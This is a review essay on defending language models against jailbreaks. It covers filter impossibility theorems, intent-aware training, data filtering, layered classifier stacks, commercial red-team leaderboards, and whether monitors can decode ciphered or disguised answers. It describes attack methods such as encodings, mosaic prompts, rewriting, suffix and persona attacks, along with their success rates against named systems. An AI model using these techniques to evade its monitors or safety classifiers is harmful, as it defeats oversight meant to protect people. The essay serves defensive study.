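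Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite virus detection as a sign that judging programs is hard in practice. Undecidability is no reason to prefer the generator's judgment, however, because the generator is also an algorithm and faces the same limit.

Their next result concerns encoded answers. If a harmful answer remains harmful when the generator encodes it for a user who can decode it, then any innocent-looking answer might be a harmful one in some code the user knows. A filter that reads only the answer can't rule this out, so to be consistent it must allow everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the generator can apply whatever code the user asks for. It doesn't cover filters that also read the request, such as exchange classifiers, because the user's encoding instructions may be visible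 in the request.

Even a filter that judged each answer correctly could fail against what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. The user collects permissible answers in separate conversations and combines them into something the system would have refused to provide. Maya could ask the assistant which room her colleagues have reserved for Friday evening, and later, in new conversations, what they ordered from the bakery and whose birthday falls that week. Each answer is harmless, but together they reveal the surprise party. In the extreme case, a system that can give only two different answers could still leak any text one bit at a time.

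The user has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the pieces, and sometimes that is the hard part. For example, a model that supplies only single letters doesn't help a user who must already know the text to put them in order.

Mosaic prompts are as much a problem for the generator as for a monitor. A generator that sees one conversation at a time doesn't know what the same user asked in another, however well it understands the current request. A monitor that uses the operator's records to compare a user's conversations over time may be better able to notice the pattern. Glukhov and colleagues propose treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, and don't recommend relying on the generator.

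### From theorems to deployed systems

The main theorem about filters proves that there are models no fast filter can protect, but not that any commercial model is one of them. In their 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior". Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it says the results about filters should hold for every filter-based system and any future technology.

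They defend the result by noting that weaknesses which once looked contrived have later caused real losses. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. In the revised paper they add that an outside body such as a regulator may not know how a model works internally, and would need a filter that works for every model. This is a good argument for regulators, but a weaker one for a developer guarding its own generator, which needs a filter for only one model.

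The theorems also provide no failure rates. In the formula for attack success, they concern P(pass | comply) for a model built to exploit the filter. For any other model, that probability could be 50% or one in a million. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability, but their proof covers only filters that are *much* faster than the model. It leaves open whether a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power could be good enough.

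Their experiments suggest that simple disguises work against small filters. They tested two open ones, Llama Guard 2 with 8 billion parameters and ShieldGemma with 2 billion, on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts as written, and between 66% and 88% under various simple encodings. ShieldGemma let through 79% as written, and between 78% and 92% when encoded. These rates cover only the input filter, so they don't show how often a generator would have decoded the request and given a harmful answer. Both filters are also far weaker than Anthropic's classifiers, which were trained against such codes.

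Disguised requests are a problem for this view too. Ball and colleagues report that a follow-up attack based on their idea succeeded against several commercial chat models that had their own safety training. Those generators evidently understood the hidden requests well enough to answer them. A generator can therefore understand a request and still make the wrong decision, so the case for this view depends on whether developers can train better judgment.

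The theorems do not rule out a probe, a kind of monitor that reads the generator's activations and takes little compute. They apply to filters that have no access to the generator's internals while the system is running. If a generator decodes a hidden request, its activations must carry the decoded meaning in some form, and a probe might detect that meaning without repeating the decoding. Experiments would have to show whether it does, and probes have their own weaknesses under attack.

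### Training the generator to work out intent

Many generators learn to refuse mainly by opening with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so an attacker who prevents that opening often gets the model to comply. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) trained models to write down what the user is really asking for before responding.

The training set had only 600 prompts. For each of 100 adversarial prompts, a larger "teacher" model wrote a short deduction of the hidden intent, followed by a safe response. The other 500 were ordinary prompts with the same kind of deduction, followed by normal answers, so that the model would not treat stating an intent as a sign of danger. After training, a marker at the end of every request prompted the model to state the intent before answering.

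The researchers tested three models on 100 harmful requests. An attack succeeded if an AI judge gave the model's answer the maximum harmfulness score, and the table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded. In the rewriting attack, another model keeps revising the request based on the target's replies. In the suffix attack, a program optimizes text added to the prompt.

| Model and attack | No added defense | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Instructed to analyze intent | Trained to state intent |
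|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting | 88 | 98 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, suffix | 90 | 92 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rewriting | 99 | 100 | 89 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, suffix | 99 | 94 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting | 98 | 96 | 60 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, suffix | 63 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

Ordinary safety fine-tuning trained the models to refuse blunt harmful requests, which they already did, and it gave almost no protection. Safety training also had a small effect in Anthropic's layer comparison. But the last column suggests that the small effect came from that kind of training, not from a limit on what generators can learn.

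The training had modest side effects. Llama lost 4.8 points on a science benchmark and 2.2 on a mathematics benchmark, while Qwen improved slightly on mathematics. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of 250 harmless prompts that contained alarming words than before the training.

A 19% success rate on requests also implies a lower success rate per attempt, because the rewriting attack had up to 45 attempts at each request and needed only one to work. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would be about 0.5% per attempt.

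The suffix results are harder to interpret because the attack was weaker against the trained models. It normally searches for text that makes a compliant opening more likely. The trained models always open with a statement of intent, so the researchers had it check the response for refusal phrases instead, which gives the search less guidance. They also didn't test an attack designed to make the model misstate the intent, which an adaptive attacker would probably try next.

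Yeo and colleagues also compared their method with classifiers. They used OpenAI's moderation service to screen the input and output of the unmodified Llama model, and separately tried Llama Guard 3. The rewriting attack succeeded on more than half of the requests with either classifier, compared with 19% for the model trained to state intent. The moderation service also caused many more false refusals on the prompts with alarming words.

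That result favors the generator, but the comparison covers only one model and two attacks, and both classifiers are general-purpose products that nobody had trained against these attacks. It is therefore weak evidence about purpose-built systems such as Constitutional Classifiers. Yeo and colleagues propose keeping a classifier to decide when the generator should stop and work out the intent behind a request, which would save computation on ordinary requests.

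In another test, they took prompts that had succeeded against unmodified models and added statements of intent written by their trained models. This stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and many on Llama, but helped Qwen much less. A generator's account of what a request means can evidently help a different model, so an operator might also pass it to a monitor.

### Rewarding safe answers

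A user's intent is sometimes impossible to determine. A question about igniting fireworks could come from a technician or from someone building a bomb. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) found that o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, fully answered such a question when it was worded neutrally but refused a slightly blunter request for the same facts. They trained later models to judge whether the answer would be safe, whatever the user's purpose.

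During reinforcement learning, each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

As an invented example, suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which also gives 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can, including suggesting other ways to reach a legitimate goal.

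Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The one trained with the new method gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe answers otherwise. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which was also trained with the new method. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones, though it differs from o3 in many other ways.

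The controlled pair of models is better evidence for the method, and the clearest gain between them was in helpfulness. Human reviewers compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and the model trained to refuse more helpful 30% of the time.

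These results don't measure resistance to a determined attacker, because the prompts came from ordinary users. The training also depends on a kind of monitor, a model that scores safety from the prompt and the final response. If that model fails to detect a disguised harmful answer, the generator gets a high reward for producing it. A generator that gives partial answers where it used to refuse may also supply more pieces for someone to combine. *ALTSTEER*, a later paper from 2026, takes a more conservative approach that keeps the model's existing boundary between answering and refusing and only makes the refusals more constructive.

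### Never learning the dangerous material

An attacker can't extract information the generator doesn't have, however well they disguise the request. Developers can try to keep dangerous information out of the generator by filtering its training data. The filter is again a classifier, but it runs before training, when no attacker is adjusting prompts to evade it and no user is waiting for a reply.

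In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. For part of the training data, a gentler version sent such documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects as those trained on ordinary data. On questions about biological threats, they scored near chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

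The filtered models' ignorance was hard to undo. They still substantially resisted further training on harmful text after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training, and often much sooner.

Deleting whole documents also throws away harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They couldn't train models large enough to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they deleted whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging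 for larger systems, but nobody has shown that the trend continues to the size of current commercial models.

A model may not have to know about a danger to refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The researchers think it learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, an easier task than judging harm. But it was poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse some medical subjects and answer others. The model trained on document-filtered data did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

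The first view's objection to filtering is that a developer can't easily reverse it for legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users' models access to a database of the missing material. That might work for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialized, but it would be harder for hacking, since programmers need much of the same knowledge that attackers do.

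### When the training fails

If a generator misjudges a request and no monitor is running, the user gets the answer, as happened when SecureBio tested an early GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off. Better training can still reduce the damage from a failure. Yuan and colleagues looked at responses about biological risks that graders had marked unsafe, and found that 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

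When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can remove any monitor and alter the generator. Yeo and colleagues found that an attacker who edits the activations of their intent-trained models can still get many harmful answers, but the edit has to be stronger than for an ordinary model, and it makes the answers worse. On questions about hazardous biology, the trained Llama model's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 60.7%, while the ordinary model's rose from 70.7% to 74.3% under the milder edit that was enough to break it. The trained models also withstood further training on 100 harmful examples, but the researchers had mixed in ten safe ones. A company offering fine-tuning can add safe examples, but an attacker with the weights would not.

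Filtering the training data holds up better against retraining, but only because it makes retraining take more effort. *DETER* (2026) aims to maximize that effort, and tests whether developers can use the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain than filtering alone does.

Filtering also gives no protection when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to questions about biological threats, as a search tool might, and the models used them well. Adding circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. An operator can prevent the retraining by keeping its weights private, but it still needs a monitor on the documents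 and search results that reach the generator.

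## The case for judging the whole system

The first two views both require more than one layer. On the third view, every layer will miss some attacks, so developers should design and test the stack as one system.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues compare a layered defense to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. They recommend several kinds of monitor alongside better-trained refusals. They work at FAR.AI, a research organization that tests the safeguards of commercial AI systems.

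### Slices with holes

Engineers call this approach defense in depth, a term from military planning that nuclear engineers and computer security specialists later adopted. Its best-known illustration comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in industry and medicine. He compared a system's safeguards to a row of Swiss cheese slices whose holes open, close and move as conditions change. If an error gets through one slice, the next one usually stops it. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up.

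The benefit of layering defenses depends on how often the layers miss the same attacks. Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in a thousand. If all three layers miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Holes can line up because they share a cause. Reason traced many of them to decisions that managers and designers made long before the accident, and one such decision can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose the organizers of Maya's surprise party give the office assistant and both of its monitors the same briefing, which doesn't mention the cake. A question about Friday's bakery order could then get past all three. Something similar could happen when a developer builds the generator and its monitors from one family of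 models, as Anthropic did for its bug-bounty prototype.

Reason's model also describes accidents, in which holes in the layers line up by chance. An attacker searches for the place where they line up and can keep searching after each failed attempt, so a stack that rarely fails in ordinary use may still fail quickly under attack.

### Combining defenses under equal conditions

Most studies test one defense at a time. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of 15 defenses against 19 attacks. The defenses were input classifiers, changes to the request (such as an added reminder to behave responsibly), and exchange classifiers, none of which require retraining the generator.

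An attack allowed 80 tries will look stronger than one allowed five. Luo and Han therefore sorted the attacks into groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of queries, from 5 to 80 across the groups. A harmful goal counted as jailbroken if any of those queries succeeded. They then picked five effective attacks to represent the rest and ran them against two older generators, Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, whose weak refusals made a defense's effect easier to see.

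For each attack they calculated the cut in its success rate:

cut = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

The table gives the average cut over the five attacks. "Usefulness" is how often an AI judge preferred the system's answers over a reference model's on ordinary instructions, averaged over three other generators.

| Stack | Average cut in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
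| Best single input classifier | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Two input classifiers | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Three input classifiers | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| Two input and two exchange classifiers | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two input classifiers, a reminder, three exchange classifiers | 97.4% | −9.2% |
| The same, with one input classifier swapped for another | 98.2% | −14.3% |

Luo and Han recommend the 97.4% stack where security matters most and the 94.6% stack where usefulness matters most. The swap in the last row gains less than one percentage point of security and loses about five points of usefulness. The monitors in the larger recommended stack have 43 billion parameters in total, several times as many as the small generator the researchers used to time the stack, and they added about two seconds to each answer.

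Some of the results could only have come from testing the layers together. One of the five attacks, which disguises the harmful request, succeeded on every goal against both generators with no defense, and on 96% and 98% of goals with only the reminder. A developer who had tested the reminder alone would probably have discarded it. Two input classifiers cut the attack's success rate to 19% and 21%, and adding three exchange classifiers barely helped, leaving it at 19% and 15%. When Luo and Han put the reminder between the two sets of classifiers, the rates fell to 5% and 6%.

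The exchange classifiers provided nearly all the protection against an attack in which another model rewrites the request. With only the two input classifiers, the attack succeeded on about half the goals, and adding the three exchange classifiers cut that to 1%. An operator who had seen only one of these attacks would have misjudged the exchange classifiers.

These interactions also expose a weakness in the method. Luo and Han chose the best defenses of each type and then combined them, which finds the best stack only if the types don't affect one another. They acknowledge that two defenses that look mediocre alone might do better together.

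### Averages and attackers

The researchers then tried their recommended stacks on two newer small models, with 200 harmful goals that mostly did not overlap with the first set. The largest stack stopped every attack on GPT-5.4 mini and cut successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by an average of 96.3%. It also refused about 8% of 250 harmless prompts, while neither model refused any on its own.

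An average cut is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because the attacker picks the attack that works. On the Gemini model, the stack of two input classifiers had an average cut of 84.8%, but the rewriting attack still succeeded on 57% of goals. Even with the largest stack, the disguise attack succeeded on 16.5% of goals, while the other four attacks failed completely.

Every attack in the study was also single-turn, meaning it consisted of one message with no prior conversation. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 commercial models, suggests that adding turns can change the results considerably. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of single-turn attacks and 11.16% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Some other models had lower rates for multi-turn attacks, so nobody can apply a standard correction to a single-turn result.

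Luo and Han also chose their five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and no attacker adjusted anything after seeing the stack. They reasonably explain that readers could have accused them of rigging the comparison if they had picked attacks to beat particular defenses. But the 97.4% figure therefore measures protection against attacks designed for other targets. The study is most useful to an operator choosing among off-the-shelf monitors for a modest generator. It is much less informative about the most capable commercial systems, which the researchers left out partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs.

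### Testing finished products

FAR.AI took the opposite approach and attacked commercial products as sold, whatever layers they contained. Outsiders rarely know how a company has built its defenses, but they can still compare companies by testing the whole system.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. The blocks combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. In July 2026, they tested all 1,500 on each product, using harmful requests from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

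Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested the combinations in stages. A combination first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tested those that passed both stages on the domain's full set of 72 requests, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

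| System | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, although the expert had not tailored them to any of the products. Random search and the expert also found the same weak spots. When the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain are ranked by success rate, the order is almost the same for both methods. A company could therefore find most of these weaknesses cheaply, without hiring a specialist.

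The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing products than for estimating what an attack would cost. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind these figures, and the ranking of the products never changed.

If 1,000 random draws contain no success, the true share of successes could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a space of 100 million combinations, that could mean up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure comes from the same kind of bound. If a universal jailbreak exists for a domain, an attacker searching this way should expect to spend at least $14,000 to find it.

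The 75% threshold is also stricter than it sounds, because the automated graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks when the team compared their results with 600 human labels. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI wrote that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". That claim is broader than the test supports, since an attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would not have counted.

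But grading errors probably don't explain the gap between the companies. The staff also checked by hand 200 randomly chosen attempts against earlier Claude and GPT models and found no real jailbreaks.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, has newer results on a different measure. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026 that was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 12 tries on the Google model and about 50 on the OpenAI one. The two companies rank in the same order as in July, but one successful attempt gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak does, so these figures don't show whether either product has become safer.

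### What a test of the whole leaves out

FAR.AI's test excluded attacks that adapt to the target because adaptive searches are expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be most effective against the strongest systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The two zeros are therefore weakest as evidence about the attackers who would trouble Anthropic and OpenAI most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies described a 100% success rate across the frontier systems tested. For some of them, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, a large improvement that still leaves an attack possible within one working day.

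The leaderboard also doesn't measure false refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a newer index that accounts for them by combining refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same type. The index tests commercial models through their makers' own services but open-weight models without any safety classifiers, so its rankings compare whole systems with generators alone.

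Neither kind of ranking shows which layer stopped an attack. Timm and colleagues provide some evidence, because they sent each product the harmful requests with no jailbreak applied and recorded how many it blocked before the generator ran. The table averages the results across their two sets of requests.

| System | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
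| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 1% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 39% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

All four products blocked most biological requests at this stage, and biology is the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. Gemini and Grok blocked few requests in most other domains, and both had universal jailbreaks in all of those domains. Someone who favors separate classifiers could fairly conclude that checks on the request provided most of the protection.

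*RefusalBench*, a May 2026 comparison of 19 models on biology research prompts, supports the same conclusion for Anthropic. The same safety-policy code appeared on 99.8% of the company's outright refusals, which the researchers attribute more to the service through which users reach the models than to the models themselves. Luo and Han's results also support this conclusion. Three input classifiers alone achieved a 94.2% cut, and the best of the much larger stacks added only four percentage points.

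GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the pattern. It blocked about 1% of plain chemical requests before generation, yet no combination became a universal jailbreak against it, so either the generator's refusals or a later monitor must have stopped the attacks. Supporters of the generator can also point to Luo and Han's first round of tests, which added no defenses. Attacks that assign the model a persona succeeded on at least 95% of goals against Vicuna, but on at most 1% against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han think newer safety training is the likely reason. If so, better generators made persona attacks nearly useless without an added monitor.

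Both replies raise the same difficulty for the third view. A stack with one excellent layer can score the same as a stack with several decent ones, even though only the second has any depth. In SecureBio's tests of an early GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the generator rarely refused on its own, but a tester who saw only the results with the classifiers on would have had no reason to suspect this.

To find out how much depth a stack has, testers must remove one layer at a time and let attackers adapt to what remains. SecureBio could make part of that comparison because it had access to the model without its classifiers, but FAR.AI could not because it used the same commercial services as any paying customer.

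## Can a monitor understand what the generator writes?

How much generator-side attacks can achieve depends on how often monitors can recover the meaning of a disguised answer. A working monitor can misjudge an answer for three reasons.

A monitor may lack context, like the one that was given only Maya's dentist's appointment. If the assistant replies in a cipher, a small monitor may be unable to decode it even when given the whole conversation. The harm may also appear only across several exchanges, as with mosaic prompts.

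### Reading the answer beside the request

The scattered requests and disguised answers that got past Anthropic's first classifiers exploited the use of separate classifiers for input and output. The input classifier checked the request while it was still in pieces, and the output classifier checked the answer without a key to which innocent words stood for which sensitive ones.

An exchange classifier reads both the request and the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that a request scattered in pieces often becomes detectable once the generator starts to answer, because the generator reassembles the pieces, often in a form that resembles the ciphers their input classifiers had learned to block. Coded language is also easier to recognize alongside the request that defines the code. They needed no new training method, since they ran their existing input classifier on the growing answer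 as well, and they cached its work on earlier text to reduce computation.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the earlier pair, but the later system with a probe eliminated this extra computation. The vulnerability counts for these systems cover every kind of attack, so they don't measure how much harder disguise in particular became.

Context doesn't help a classifier that can't decode the message. But a monitor can sometimes block a message it can't read by blocking any attempt to set up a code, as Anthropic's input classifiers do. This works against obvious ciphers, though it also means refusing some people who have honest reasons to use encoded text. It is much less effective against messages disguised as ordinary prose.

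### What disguise costs the attacker

The two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's science score from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing on the four-option test would score 25%, so the raw scores understate the damage. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one attack and 49% under the other.

Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the request. Swapping a few sensitive words for innocent ones probably reduces a generator's accuracy much less than writing a whole answer in code. If so, the disguises that call for an exchange classifier are also among those that reduce accuracy least, although Cunningham and colleagues did not measure this.

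Jailbreaking reduces a generator's accuracy less as generators improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 attacks on Claude models of varying strength, using harmless questions from five science benchmarks. For each attack, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, as a real attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7%.

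The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the benchmarks, with the attacked scores averaged over all the attacks. The cloning questions are about multi-step laboratory procedures.

| Model | Science, no attack | Science, attacked | Cloning, no attack | Cloning, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 57.6 | 39.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 75.8 | 62.7 |
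| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4 | 87.3 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Opus 4.6 scored higher on the science questions under attack than Opus 4.5 did without an attack. In general, an attacked model scored about as well as an unattacked model one or two tiers below it. Stronger models' scores drop less, largely because these models are better at decoding. Opus 4.5, for example, could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues found the same trend in another model family, where the gap between reasoning in plain text and in cipher narrowed as the models got larger (*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, 2025).

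The 7.7% figure is still a poor estimate of how much accuracy the generator loses in a successful generator-side attack. Nine of the 28 attacks used no cipher and barely reduced the stronger models' accuracy. Even if those nine had caused no loss, the average for the 19 ciphers would be only about 11%. But that average still includes failed attacks, because most of the attacks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests on three guarded models. Complex ciphers evaded the exchange classifier on 52% to 92% of requests and reduced the generator's accuracy by roughly a third. (An exchange counts as evasion whenever the classifier doesn't block it, so some of the answers may have been useless.) One monitor-side attack evaded the classifier on at least 92% of requests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

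Attacks also reduce the model's performance more on long tasks. The team set a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training to work as a biology research agent, and nine of the attacks cut its scores by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets. Without instructions to stay in cipher, the agent decoded its task once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could have read. When the team told it to stay in cipher, it did so on only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. These results are preliminary, and a better-designed attack might reduce performance less.

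Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, even though the ciphers that work are still expensive, because the loss tends to shrink as models get stronger.

### Decoding before screening

If a monitor can't read a disguised message, another model could translate it first. Sharma and colleagues did this when they graded red teamers' attacks on the first classifiers. One model read the original prompt and wrote instructions for decoding the answer, and a second model followed them before grading began. No user was waiting for a reply, so the extra steps could take time. *DecipherGuard* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version designed for live use. Detectors spot a disguised request, a further step reverses the disguise, and Llama Guard reads the result. The system can reverse only the disguises that its detectors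 recognize.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the protected generator itself as the decoder. The generator first transcribed any text in an image, then restated the request in plain language without answering it. An input classifier read the restatement, and if the restatement passed, the generator answered the original request. In a stricter setup, the classifier also read the undecoded text, and the system blocked the request if either version looked harmful.

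The team tested five classifiers with two small generators that accept images. They put each of 100 harmful goals into eleven disguises, five in text and six in images, and counted the goal as achieved if any of the eleven worked. They measured false refusals on harmless prompts chosen to sound harmful. The table gives percentages for one of the generators. Without a classifier, that generator complied with 89% of the harmful goals and refused 25.8% of the harmless prompts.

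| Input classifier | Attack success: alone | Decoded text | Both texts | False refusals: alone | Decoded text | Both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48.2 | 62.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49.3 | 62.0 | 83.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 61.8 |

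Decoding alone gave mixed results across ten pairings of classifier and generator, and none of its effects on attack success remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reading both texts lowered attack success and raised false refusals in all ten pairings. No configuration kept attack success at or below 40% while keeping false refusals below 70%.

The gains came mostly from the image attacks. Four of the classifiers read only text, so a request inside an image gave them almost nothing to judge. WildGuard blocked 92% of the image attacks when it received a raw transcript, up from 9%, but only about 69% when it received the decoded restatement. Most of the benefit came from supplying the missing text, and the decoding step lost some of it. The transcript also led WildGuard to block 69% of the harmless image prompts, up from none.

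The losses came from requests disguised as program code. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of these when it read the code, but only 21% after the generator had turned them into prose. It had been reacting partly to the format, since it blocked 61% of harmless requests in the same code wrapper, compared with 10% without it. WildGuard caught only 28% of the code attacks before decoding, so decoding barely reduced its detection of them, and it kept its gains on images. The code attack had a large effect on the overall result, because without it decoding would have significantly reduced attack success in nine of the ten pairings.

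A weak decoder may explain part of the problem. The transcripts kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, and the decoded versions about 40%. A decoder ten times larger still had to trade off stopping attacks against avoiding false refusals, but Zhang and colleagues tried it on only nine of the eleven disguises. They also didn't test monitors that read answers, which might have caught many of the attacks that got through. The practical lesson is to give the classifier both the original text and the decoded version, and to choose one that can read both without refusing most of the harmless prompts. Decoding roughly doubled the running time.

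A monitor may decode an encoded request and still wrongly pass it. To look for such cases, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, trained a probe on the activations of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on plain harmful and harmless text, then applied it to the same classifiers' activations on encoded text. Where the probe detected harm but the classifier passed the request, the harmful meaning was available to the classifier, which failed to act on it.

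The team found this clearly with only one disguise, text interspersed with invisible characters. It occurred on about 8 of 100 harmful prompts for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard. An early version of the analysis suggested that Llama Guard 3 decoded 77 of 100 prompts in a simple cipher and blocked none. But the model Llama Guard 3 was built from couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe must have been picking up something else. On genuine ciphers, neither classifier blocked more than 2% of harmful prompts. The probe can't show whether the classifiers failed to decode these prompts or decoded them in a form it doesn't detect.

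### Stronger monitors and activations

An operator could also pay for a monitor closer in ability to the generator. The theorem about fast filters doesn't apply to such a monitor. Youstra and colleagues tested a capable Claude model from 2024 as a monitor and told it to watch for ciphers. It caught every harmful message in several simple ciphers, but only 46% of those hidden in one kind of innocent-looking verse. OpenAI's moderation service caught essentially none in any cipher.

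However, a more capable model isn't necessarily better at detection. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared monitors that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% of harmful requests that another model had worked into a story, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Pro flagged half as many harmless security questions as Flash, so some of the difference comes from Pro's higher threshold for flagging requests.

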